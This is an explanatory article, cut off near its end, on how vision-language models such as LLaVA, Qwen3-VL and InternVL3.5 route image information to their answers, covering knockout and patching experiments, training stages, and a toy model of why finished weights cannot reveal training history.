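# How visual pathways emerge during the training of vision-language models, and why inference-time analysis cannot settle it

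## What are visual pathways, and when in training could they form?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images. It turns a picture into a series of vectors, puts those vectors into the same input sequence as the words of a question, and answers in text. Openly released examples include LLaVA, an academic model from 2023, Qwen3-VL from Alibaba's Qwen team, and InternVL3.5 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A visual pathway is the route that information about the picture, such as an object's shape, takes through the language model from input to answer. Researchers have found two such routes in finished models, but how training produces them is much less settled.

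### From picture to answer

A vision-language model might be given a drawing of a red square above a blue circle and asked, "What shape is at the top?" LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient model to follow because it was trained only on public data, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its whole training recipe.

An image first passes through the vision encoder, which in LLaVA-1.5 is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector for each of the 576 patches. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because they differ in size from its word vectors and represent information differently. A small trained module called the connector, or projector, maps each one to the kind of vector the language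 model uses for a word. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix $W$. It computed $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the result. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network.

The resulting vectors are the image tokens. They don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary, but the language model processes them exactly as it processes words. The query tokens, which are the word pieces of the question, come next in the sequence. The last position is the final token. In a chat-style prompt, this is usually formatting that opens the model's reply, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at this position. For the drawing above, that vector has to end up favouring "square", so information from the image tokens has to reach it.

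The sequence now passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Every position has a running vector, and each layer adds to it twice, once through attention and once through a feed-forward block. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this architecture, specifies that the feed-forward block works on each position separately. The block can therefore transform only the information a position already holds.

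Attention does the fetching. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head works like this: position $t$ produces a query vector $q_t$ (no relation to the query tokens), every position $i$ up to and including $t$ offers a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the head takes a weighted mixture of the values,

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

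where $d$ is the length of the vectors. If the query at $t$ matches the key at $i$ well, the weight $a_{ti}$ is large and most of what arrives at $t$ comes from $i$. The layer passes these mixtures through one more matrix and adds the results to the running vector at $t$.

*Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, states that, as a consequence, attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from the algebra, where only the attention pattern acts on the index numbering the positions. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence, but the three VLM families named above are not hybrids. So "routing"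 here means, fairly literally, which positions read from which others, at which layers, and what they pick up.

The condition $i \le t$ in the formula means that a position can read only from itself and from earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, the question tokens can read from the image tokens, but the image tokens cannot read from the question, so their contents are the same whatever the user asks.

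### The two routes

In the main study of the subject, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) define a pathway as a set of attention links among the image tokens $\mathcal{I}$, the query tokens $\mathcal{T}$ and the final token $x_n$. The direct pathway consists of the links from $\mathcal{I}$ to $x_n$. The text-mediated pathway needs two sets of links in sequence, from $\mathcal{I}$ to $\mathcal{T}$ and from $\mathcal{T}$ to $x_n$.

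For the drawing, the direct pathway would work roughly as follows. The image tokens from the upper half of the picture keep a usable record of "square" as they pass through the layers. At some later layer, the final token attends to them and picks up the record. The final token still depends on the question for what to look for (a shape) and where (the top), but the question's words carry no visual content.

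On the text-mediated pathway, the tokens for "shape" or "top" attend to the image tokens at some middle layer, and their vectors come to encode "square". At a later layer, the final token gets the answer by attending to those text tokens, so attention to the image tokens is no longer necessary.

Salazar and colleagues found that all three model families use both routes, and that the route used depends on the task, the kind of image and sometimes the prompt. They also found that the text-mediated route can act as a fallback pathway, which a model does not normally rely on but can use when its usual route is blocked. Some visual information may also take a third route, through the prompt's formatting tokens, which belong to neither $\mathcal{I}$ nor $\mathcal{T}$.

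Both pathways have to be learned at some point in training, since neither is built into the model as a component. Both depend on the weights that produce queries, keys and values, and a pathway exists only to the extent that those weights make one position's queries match another's keys. The direct pathway requires image tokens that keep the relevant fact in readable form, and heads that attend from the final position to the tokens holding it. The text-mediated pathway requires heads that attend from the question's positions to the image, and further heads that attend from the final position to the question.

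Design choices limit which visual pathways a model can learn during training. The original LLaVA paper describes training conversations that randomly place the first question before or after the image. When the question comes first, its tokens cannot attend to the image, so the text-mediated pathway is closed for that example and the final token must get visual information another way. The VLM *LoopVL* (2026) instead lets image and question tokens attend to each other during training, so image tokens can also take up information from the question. These conditions differ enough that one should not expect the same pathways to form, though they might.

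### What each stage of training can change

Most VLMs are adapted models, built from a language model already trained on text. That first stage, text-only pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token of ordinary documents, and the model's attention weights take shape without any images. The vision encoder is trained separately.

The connector stage comes next. For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues kept both the encoder and the language model frozen and trained only the matrix $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. They compare this to training "a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". Since the attention weights are frozen, training can change only the image tokens that the existing heads receive. That may be enough to bring a route into use, because a head reads from whatever matches its queries.

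There is a little evidence that training on text alone is enough for attention weights to carry visual information to the final token. The LLaVA-1.5 paper includes some answers that LLaVA gave directly after the connector stage, before any instruction tuning, when its attention weights had been learned entirely from text. When asked the colour of a man's shirt, the model answered that it was yellow. This is only one example, and the answer could have been a lucky guess. It also doesn't show which route the colour information took through the model.

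The newest work on the connector stage suggests that it does rather little. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that training on 10 to 20% of the usual 558,000 image-caption pairs gave most of the benefit. They then skipped the stage and calculated a connector from summary statistics of the two sets of vectors (their means, main directions and spread), without using captioned images. After the usual instruction tuning, models with this calculated connector beat the standard pipeline in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. The remaining gaps were mostly on tasks that require reading text in images. Benchmark scores don't directly measure routes, but these results fit poorly with the idea that the connector stage has to teach image tokens a detailed match with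 particular heads.

Instruction tuning is where the language model itself starts to change. The training data now consists of questions or instructions about images, with answers, and both the connector and the language model learn from them. (Some developers train the encoder too.) The quantity that training minimises is

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(\text{answer token}_i \mid \text{image},\ \text{question},\ \text{earlier answer tokens}).$$

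The training objective depends only on the model's answer. A model gets the same score whether it reads "square" from the image tokens or from the word "top", so if it comes to prefer one route, the preference must come from its initial weights, the training examples, or the way learning proceeds.

Larger models follow this outline loosely. The table compares the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with those in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

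| Model | Starting language model | Connector alone | Connector and language model together | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna | 558,000 pairs, about 6 hours | 665,000 samples, about 20 hours | nothing further |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3 | 67 billion tokens | about 2.1 trillion tokens | supervised tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3 or GPT-OSS | no such stage | about 250 billion tokens | supervised tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning |

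In Qwen3-VL, the connector stage uses only about 3% of the tokens before post-training, and the full model then learns from ordinary text and many kinds of visual data long before supervised tuning begins. Its design also differs, adding extra visual features to the image positions in the first three layers of the language model so that image information enters at several depths. InternVL3.5 has no connector-only stage in its published recipe. Since Salazar and colleagues found both pathways in InternVL3.5 too, apparently neither pathway requires a separate connector stage.

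The last column covers training on the model's finished answers. Preference training pushes the model towards better-rated answers and away from worse ones, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it generates itself. Both can alter attention weights, so both could in principle strengthen or weaken a route. These stages can use very little data. In *LoopVL*, the reinforcement stage used 6 million tokens, compared with 16.81 billion for supervised tuning, although token counts are a poor guide to how much a stage changes a model's internals.

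The alternative is a natively multimodal model, which learns from images and text together from the start, so its language skills are never complete before it sees an image. Wang and colleagues call InternVL3.5's joint stage "native" pre-training, but its language model has already been trained on text by then, so by the definition used here it is an adapted model, as are the other two in the table. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) leave comparing the internals of native and adapted models to future work.

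### Inherited, adjusted or built

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. An adapted model that goes through the two usual steps has three natural checkpoints: the text-only language model, the same language model with a trained connector attached, and the model after instruction tuning. The question is what happens to each pathway between these checkpoints. Each pathway has three possible origins.

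A pathway could be *inherited* from a text-only model, even though that model has no image tokens. Suppose its input is "A red square is above a blue circle", followed by the same question about the top. The model must get "square" from the description to the final token, either directly or through the question's words. If it has heads that do this, and if image tokens resemble a description closely enough for those heads to respond, the same heads could work for pictures with no change to their weights.

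Training on images may instead have *adjusted* the pathway. In this case, the links already existed but were weak, sat at other layers or served other tasks, and the later stages changed their strength, location or use. Finally, training on images could have *built* the pathway by changing the attention weights to create links where no usable ones of the kind existed before.

Different pathways, or parts of the same pathway, could form at different points in training. The text-mediated pathway is the obvious candidate for a mixed origin. A text-only model constantly has to read a question's words from the final position, but reading a picture from the positions of those words is at least superficially new.

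Salazar and colleagues list the emergence of the pathways among the things they do not address. They describe their analysis as "inference-time only", meaning that they ran and modified finished models without using the training history.

Knowing when visual pathways form would help people who train VLMs decide where to spend effort. Palacios and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5 but updated only the connector and layers 6 to 16 of the language model. The resulting model kept 98.9% of the fully tuned model's average score, and training took about 14% less time. Updating all the other layers instead gave 93.7%. Because they compared scores and not routes, tuning may have built new links in those middle layers or strengthened existing ones. If it strengthened existing links, a shorter tuning run that uses less compute might be enough. If it built new ones, the choice of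 training examples could decide which routes the model ends up with.

When a pathway forms also matters for fixing errors. Some proposed fixes make the final token attend more to the image tokens while the model runs. Salazar and colleagues point out that this affects only the direct pathway, while several of the tasks they studied use a pathway through the question's words. To fix the fault in training instead, a developer has to know which stage to revisit. If the fault is in attention weights learned during text-only pretraining, adding more captions to the connector stage may well not help, because that stage leaves those weights unchanged.

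## Which pathways do finished models use?

Researchers find a finished model's pathways by interfering with it while it answers a question and checking whether the answer changes. Attention weights, which show how strongly each token attends to the image, are easier to inspect but can mislead. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each attention head contributed when a model named the main object in a picture. It found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little.

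Most studies therefore intervene in one of two ways. Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to others. Causal patching leaves every link in place and changes the information in some tokens. The two methods can point to different routes in the same model on the same question.

### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced attention knockout to study how text-only models recall facts. The method stops position $t$ from attending to position $i$ by adding $-\infty$ to the score $q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ that sets the attention weight $a_{ti}$. The exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, so the weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1.

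Suppose an attention head at the final token puts 50% of its weight on the image tokens, 30% on the question and 20% on formatting. If a researcher blocks attention to the image tokens, the weights become 0%, 60% and 40%. Blocking removes the image's contribution to this head, but it also doubles the contribution of everything else, which can have its own effects.

To test whether a model uses a pathway, researchers block a link in it and compare the model's answer with the one from an untouched run. For the direct pathway, they block the final token from reading the image tokens. The text-mediated pathway has two links, and blocking either should be enough to break it. Researchers can block a link in every layer or in only a few neighbouring ones. Blocking a few layers shows roughly where in the model the link matters, but the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer.

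In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, using 100 questions about objects, such as "What is on the bed?". They first checked which image tokens hold information about an object. When they replaced the tokens that covered the object, plus their immediate neighbours, with an average token, the model failed 87% of the questions it had answered correctly. When they replaced 40 random tokens instead, it still answered all of those questions correctly.

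Neo and colleagues then stopped the final token from reading the object's tokens and their neighbours, about ten layers at a time. Blocking layers 1 to 10 had no effect. Blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of normal, and blocking all layers reduced it to 67%. They concluded that the model extracts object information directly from the image tokens in its middle to late layers. But some of the answers the model still got right under the full block may have come from the rest of the image, which the final token could still read, and others may have arrived by another route.

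In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used the same method but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied four LLaVA models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 that Neo and colleagues used. They asked six types of question, from choosing a material ("wood or metal?") to comparing two objects. They blocked nine layers at a time and recorded the percentage change in the probability of the model's original answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25%.

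In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, stopping the final token from reading the question cut this probability by up to about 30%. Stopping it from reading the image made almost no difference, apart from a slight effect on one question type. Stopping the question's tokens from reading the image had the largest effects. Blocking this in the first few layers cut the probability by about 60% on average, and four of the six question types showed a second drop, of about 21%, when the block was around layer 10.

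Zhang and colleagues also separated the image patches showing the objects in the question from the rest. The drop in the lower layers came mainly from the other patches, and the later drop mainly from the object patches. By their account, general information about the image moves into the question's words first, followed by the details relevant to the question. The final token then receives the result from those words in the middle layers. They found this text-mediated pathway for every type of question.

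Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found both routes when they studied longer answers in *What's in the Image?*. They asked InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, to "describe the image" for 80 photographs. Another language model then compared the objects in the normal description with those in the description under knockout and scored the match from 0 to 1. Even nearly unaffected descriptions scored only about 0.8, because the scoring model did not always identify objects the same way.

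When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the answer's words from attending to the image tokens at every layer, the descriptions still scored 0.4. The instruction's words evidently carried enough information about the image to convey its main objects. When they instead blocked the instruction's words from attending to the image, the score was zero, even though the answer's words could still attend to every image token. They also found that words about a particular object attended strongly to its region of the image, and concluded that fine details come directly from that region.

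### Causal patching

Knockout results are ambiguous. If accuracy holds up after blocking a link, the model may never have used that link, or it may have used it and switched to another when it was blocked. Salazar and colleagues used causal patching to tell these cases apart.

Causal patching needs two images for which the same question has different answers. Take the drawing from the previous section, with a red square above a blue circle, and make a second drawing with a red star in place of the square. The question for both is "What shape is at the top?" The researcher first runs the model on the star drawing and saves the vector at every position after every layer. The researcher then runs the model on the square drawing, but at some layer $\ell$ overwrites the vectors of one group of tokens with the saved ones from the same positions. The remaining layers run normally. If the model now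 answers "star", the vectors in that group carried the information that determined the answer.

The restoration score measures how far the patch moved the prediction. It uses the probability of the answer "star" in three runs: $p_{\text{square}}$ in an ordinary run on the square drawing, $p_{\text{star}}$ in an ordinary run on the star drawing, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ in the patched run on the square drawing. Then

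$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{square}}}{p_{\text{star}} - p_{\text{square}}}.$$

With made-up numbers, suppose the model gives "star" a probability of 0.02 on the square drawing and 0.92 on the star drawing. After the patch on the square drawing, it gives "star" 0.74. The score is

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.02}{0.92 - 0.02} = \frac{0.72}{0.90} = 0.8,$$

so the patch moved the prediction 80% of the way to the other image's answer. Salazar and colleagues cut off values below 0 or above 1, and used only pairs where the model answered both images correctly.

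At each layer, they separately patched the image tokens, the question's tokens and the final token. The two pathways should produce different patterns. On the direct pathway, patching the image tokens changes the answer in the layers before their information reaches the final token, and patching the question's tokens has no effect at any layer. On the text-mediated pathway, the answer changes when the image tokens are patched in early layers, the question's tokens in middle layers, or the final token in late layers.

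Salazar and colleagues also ran a cruder version, replacing the question's vectors at every layer at once. The question tokens then consistently carry "star" while the image tokens carry "square", and the final prediction shows which group the model relies on.

### Three tasks

The main experiments tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks. The model had to name an object (recognition), give one object's position relative to another (spatial relations), or give an object's position in the image (localization). Each task used 400 synthetic drawings of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid, and the drawings in each pair differed only in the feature the question was about.

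Salazar and colleagues also used photographs. For recognition, they took the questions from Neo and colleagues, mostly "What is the person holding?", and paired photographs that shared a question but showed different objects. For the other two tasks, they mirrored each photograph so that "left" became "right". Without the image, accuracy on the drawings fell from 100% to about 25%, which is chance with four answers, so the model needed the image.

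The table shows how often the prediction followed the question tokens when those tokens carried information from the other image at every layer. In nearly all remaining cases, the prediction followed the image tokens.

| Task | Images | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Spatial relations | Drawings | 98.0% | 79.5% | 100% |
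| Spatial relations | Photographs | 91.4% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Localization | Drawings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Localization | Photographs | 89.9% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Recognition almost always used the direct pathway. The 3.3% for photographs is two pairs out of 61. Patching one layer at a time gave the same result, with no effect from the question's tokens at any depth. For spatial relations, the effect of patching moved from the image tokens to the question's tokens and then to the final token, on drawings and on all five sets of photographs. Patching three neighbouring layers together didn't change the pattern for any task.

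Localization is harder to explain, because the route changed with the images while the question stayed the same. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain distracting objects, so the model may have to find the right object before saying where it is. Unlike the drawings, the photograph pairs also tested only left against right, and mirroring a photograph moves everything in it, whereas each pair of drawings moved a single shape.

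InternVL3.5-4B followed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B, though with somewhat lower scores for the question's tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated pathway for localization even on the drawings, which have only one shape and no distractors. Visual clutter therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for LLaVA.

Rephrasing the question did not change the dominant route for any task. Across four phrasings of the relations question, the share of predictions on drawings that followed the text ranged from 86.5% to 98%.

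When the recognition prompt ended with "Answer only with" and a list of shapes, instead of asking for a single word, patching the question's tokens in the middle layers began to change the answer. Accuracy on the drawings was 100% with both prompts, so the task had not become harder. Perhaps the model compares each listed word with the image and stores a match at that word's token, which the final token then attends to, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The same change of prompt did not switch the dominant route for relations or localization.

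These results partly reconcile the earlier studies. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name objects without giving it options, the setting in which Salazar and colleagues found the direct pathway. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used contain the possible answers ("bed or door?"), and others require comparing objects. Each group may be right about its own questions, in which case Zhang and colleagues' claim that different tasks share the same routing would be too broad.

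### The fallback pathway

A model that normally reads an object's identity from the image tokens may also carry that information in the question's tokens. Salazar and colleagues tested this with corrupted patching. They replaced the image with random noise and, at every layer, inserted the question's vectors from a run with the real image. Since the image tokens no longer contained anything useful, a correct answer had to come from the question's tokens.

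They also ran knockouts at all layers. The table gives the accuracy recovered by corrupted patching on images the model had originally answered correctly, and the percentage-point change in accuracy under each knockout. All figures are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Task and images | Correct with noise image and original question vectors | Final token can't read image | Question can't read image | Final token can't read question |
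|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, drawings | 100% | 0 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Relations, photographs | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, drawings | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localization, photographs | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The question's tokens held enough information to recover the answer in at least 81.9% of cases, even for recognition, where the model normally doesn't use them. Replacing the noise with a black or white image raised the figure for recognition on photographs to 91.7%, so the noise probably caused part of the shortfall.

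Localization on drawings shows how the choice of measure can affect the result. Accuracy was 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08. Salazar and colleagues measured accuracy by checking which of the four allowed words had the highest probability, and it was always the correct one. The restoration score uses the correct word's probability, which was tiny. In 399 of 400 cases, the patched model's preferred word was "center", which was not an allowed answer.

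Blocking the final token from reading the image barely affected accuracy on any task, even though patching had shown that the model relies on that link for recognition. Salazar and colleagues explain this by treating text mediation as a fallback pathway, in which the model uses information already present in the question's tokens when the direct link is blocked.

Earlier work on text-only models found that backup components partly compensate when the main ones fail. Here the compensation is almost complete. On photographs, localization accuracy even rose by 3.6 points, and Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct pathway sometimes acts as a noisy competing signal.

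The drawings also suggest a fallback in the other direction. For relations, 98% of predictions followed the question's tokens under patching, yet accuracy fell by only 10.5 points when those tokens were blocked from attending to the image. In most cases the model must have obtained the answer another way, either directly or through formatting tokens. This alternative worked less well on photographs, where the same block lowered accuracy by 34.9 points.

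### What each method can show

Suppose a model has two complete routes and normally uses only one. Blocking either route leaves accuracy unchanged, so someone relying on knockouts alone might conclude that neither matters. A knockout shows whether the model *can* answer without a link, but removing the link also changes how the rest of the model behaves, and the answer may then come from a route the model doesn't normally use.

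Patching keeps every link open and changes only the information on one side. If the prediction doesn't change, the model was not using those tokens to answer, even if they contain everything it needs. This is why Salazar and colleagues treat patching as evidence of what a model normally *does*. When the model recognizes drawings, the question's tokens contain the shape and are sufficient for answering, but the model doesn't use them while the image tokens are available. Establishing this requires all three tests.

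Patching is still artificial. In an ordinary run, the question tokens and the image tokens carry consistent information from the same picture. Replacing one group creates a conflict, and the result shows which group determines the answer. A weaker contribution from the other group could go unnoticed, especially when the model is so confident that a small effect hardly changes the probabilities. "The model uses the direct pathway" therefore means that the direct pathway determines the answer when the two conflict. This is strong but indirect evidence about normal use.

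Knockouts can also exaggerate a link's importance. When the question's tokens could not read the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's recognition accuracy on drawings fell from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its accuracy without any image. But the final token could still read all the image tokens during the knockout, and patching gave the same overall pattern for recognition in LLaVA as in Qwen, with the image tokens determining the answer. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that recognition depends entirely on text mediation.

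One possible explanation is that the block disrupts the question's tokens so badly that the final token can no longer pick out the relevant information from the image. Zhang and colleagues found that the question's tokens take in a lot of image information in the first few layers of LLaVA, so a model trained with that information may perform poorly without it. The complete collapse that Kaduri and colleagues saw under the same kind of block would also fit this explanation. This is a guess, but as long as it remains possible, a large drop after a knockout doesn't prove that the answer itself normally travels over the blocked link.

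### Formatting tokens and individual heads

If relations are text-mediated, blocking the final token from attending to the question should lower accuracy substantially, but the last column of the knockout table shows a drop of at most 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, but suggest that the model may have used the direct pathway instead, or that the information may have gone through the prompt's formatting tokens, which none of their blocks covered.

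Work by Kim and colleagues makes the formatting tokens a serious candidate. They asked ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families to name the main object in a photograph. They first disabled one attention head at a time by replacing what it read from the image with an average. This revealed little. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect, apparently because other heads did the same job.

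They then disabled many heads at once, in different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results. Let $z_k$ be 1 if head $k$ works normally and 0 if it is disabled. The predicted score of the correct answer is

$$\hat{\pi}(z) = b + \sum_k \theta_k z_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ estimates the contribution of head $k$. This simple sum explained more than 77% of the variation on average in every model. The important heads were generally in the middle to late layers, and models used similar heads for objects with similar meanings, whatever their size or position.

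Kim and colleagues also found that they had to remove considerably more heads to make the model fail than they had to keep for it to work, and the gap grew with model size. A small set of heads is enough to answer, but others can take over when that set is removed. Salazar and colleagues found a similar fallback between groups of tokens.

To see which text tokens receive the image information, Kim and colleagues kept only the most important heads and blocked one text token at a time. The information went to the final token and to the word marking the start of the assistant's reply. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping only these destinations preserved about 98% of the correct answer's score. The question's words, which they had expected to matter most, received no significant image information through the heads they kept.

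This agrees with Salazar and colleagues' finding that the question's tokens play no part in ordinary recognition. It also weakens one piece of evidence for the fallback pathway. If the knockout stops the final token from reading the image but not the formatting tokens just before it, the model may stay accurate by using those tokens instead of the question's words. Corrupted patching is better evidence because only the question's tokens contained information about the picture in that test. Even then, the information may have passed through formatting tokens on its way to the final token.

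Heads can also reveal cases where the two pathways work together. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions like "What is the letter inside the star?" Sixteen "binding heads" at the word "star" match the word to the image to locate its panel. Another 16 "relay heads" carry this location to the final token, where 32 "gaze heads" use it to read the letter.

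The evidence comes from a more detailed form of patching, in which Gandikota and colleagues copied the outputs of the binding heads from one run to another with a different image and question. In 85.9% of cases, the model then gave the letter that appeared in its own image at the other run's location. Copying the outputs of the same number of random heads had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases. The word "star" passed on the location, and the letter itself came directly from the image.

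The task doesn't fit either pathway well, since it needs both visual information that passes through the question and a direct reading of the image. It may also help explain the difference between Salazar and colleagues' tasks. In a question about spatial relations, the location is most of the answer, so a model that records it in the question's tokens needs little more from the image. To name an object, the model still has to read the object's identity from the image. But this wouldn't explain why Qwen3-VL uses the direct pathway for localization on drawings.

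Gandikota and colleagues also found a backup route. When they blocked the gaze heads from reading the image, 88.2% of answers remained correct, because the tokens between "star" and the final token (a question mark, the start of the reply and formatting) had also read the letter. When they blocked this route as well, only 2.6% remained correct. In this task, at least, they could identify the usual route and its backup precisely enough to disable both together.

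### Longer answers

Almost all of Salazar and colleagues' measurements concern one predicted word. They partly addressed this limitation by writing the start of an answer for the model, such as "The square is located at the", and patching those words along with the question. The dominant routes stayed the same. But the model had not generated those words, and the test covered only the word that completes the answer.

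In a real list or description, the model also has to keep track of what it has already written. Gandikota and colleagues studied this using strips of six panels, four of which matched the question. After the model writes a letter, largely the same binding heads link that letter to the panel it came from. The comma that follows then stores roughly how far through the strip the model has got, and the model usually picks the next matching panel after that position. When the researchers blocked information from passing from the letter to the comma, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases.

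The routing therefore changes as the answer grows. The words the model has already generated, which are neither image tokens nor part of the question, begin to take up information from the image and influence what the next token attends to. In ordinary photographs, blocking the comma's attention to the object just described made the model name that object again in 79.6% of cases.

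## Why can a finished model not show how its pathways formed?

Knockouts, patching and copying the outputs of single heads all work on one fixed set of weights. They show which routes those weights support and which route the model relies on for a given question, but not how training produced the weights. That problem divides into five questions.

1. When did the route appear? At some point in training, patching the question's tokens must have begun to change the model's answers about spatial relations.
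2. In what order did the routes appear? The final token may have read objects from the image before the question's words held any visual content, or only afterwards.
3. What did the route develop from? The heads that now carry "square" from a picture may once have carried the word "square" from a sentence.
4. Which data, or which training objective, caused it? The text-mediated pathway might never have formed without questions that compare two objects.
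5. Did its formation depend on something that has since disappeared?

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a researcher could establish that the text-mediated pathway appeared halfway through instruction tuning and still not know which training examples were responsible. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) distinguish why a model did something on a particular input from why it developed the behaviour at all. They think most research on the internals of models describes computations without explaining why they developed.

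### A toy model with two routes

The following toy model is an invented illustration and comes from no study. It has three adjustable numbers, and its output is

$$y = d + ab.$$

The number $d$ represents the direct pathway, and the product $ab$ represents the text-mediated pathway, where $a$ is the link from the image to the question and $b$ is the link from the question to the final token. The target output is 1, and training minimises the squared error $(1 - d - ab)^2$. Any combination with $d + ab = 1$ fits perfectly, so we cannot tell from the final error how much each pathway contributes to the output.

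Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. If $r = 1 - d - ab$ is the part of the target still missing and $\eta$ is a small step size, the steps are

$$\Delta d = 2\eta r, \qquad \Delta a = 2\eta r\, b, \qquad \Delta b = 2\eta r\, a.$$

The step for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the step for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so the text-mediated route learns slowly while both of its links are weak.

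Start with $d = 0$ and $a = b = 0.1$. The product $ab$ at first grows at $a^2 + b^2 = 0.02$ times the speed of $d$, which is fifty times slower. By the time the error has gone, $d$ is about 0.94 and $ab$ about 0.06. Now start with $a = b = 0.5$ instead. The product begins at half the speed of $d$ and gets faster as it grows, and training ends near $d = 0.42$ and $ab = 0.58$. (For very small steps there is a neat solution. If both links start at $s$ and $d$ starts at 0, then $a = b = s e^{d}$ throughout, and the final $d$ solves $d + s^2 e^{2d} = 1$.)

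The two runs had the same target and both fit it perfectly, but they ended with opposite preferences because they had different starting points. An adapted VLM starts its training on images with the attention weights left by text-only pretraining. Two VLMs with different text-only pretraining could therefore go through identical training on images and still route visual information differently.

Training can also reach the second endpoint in two stages. The first stage holds $d$ at 0 and trains only $a$ and $b$ until their product is 0.58. The second holds $a$ and $b$ fixed and trains $d$, which rises to 0.42 and stops.

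| Start ($d = 0$ in every run) | Training schedule | Final $d$ | Final $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = b = 0.1$ | all three together | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| $a = b = 0.5$ | all three together | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| $a = b = 0.5$ | $a$ and $b$ first, then $d$ | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| $a = b = 0.1$ | $a$ and $b$ first, then $d$ | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The last three runs end with the same weights, $d \approx 0.42$ and $a = b \approx 0.76$, but their histories differ. Both routes grew at once when all three numbers trained together, while the text-mediated route came first in the staged runs. In the runs that started from 0.5, a text-mediated route of strength 0.25 existed before training began. In the staged run that started from 0.1, training built nearly all of that route. Without that run's first stage, $d$ alone would have risen to 0.99.

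No test on the final weights can distinguish two training histories that end with the same weights. An inference-time measurement $M(\theta, x)$ depends only on the weights $\theta$ and on the inputs and interventions $x$ that the researcher chooses. If histories A and B end with $\theta_A = \theta_B$, then $M(\theta_A, x) = M(\theta_B, x)$ for every $x$. This holds for knockouts, patching, and any future inference-time method. In statistical terms, the training history is non-identifiable from these measurements, which means that different histories can produce the same data.

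### Traces of training in the final weights

A real VLM has billions of weights, so two different training histories will hardly ever produce exactly the same ones. The strict argument therefore does not rule out that the final weights hold traces of how they formed, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do.

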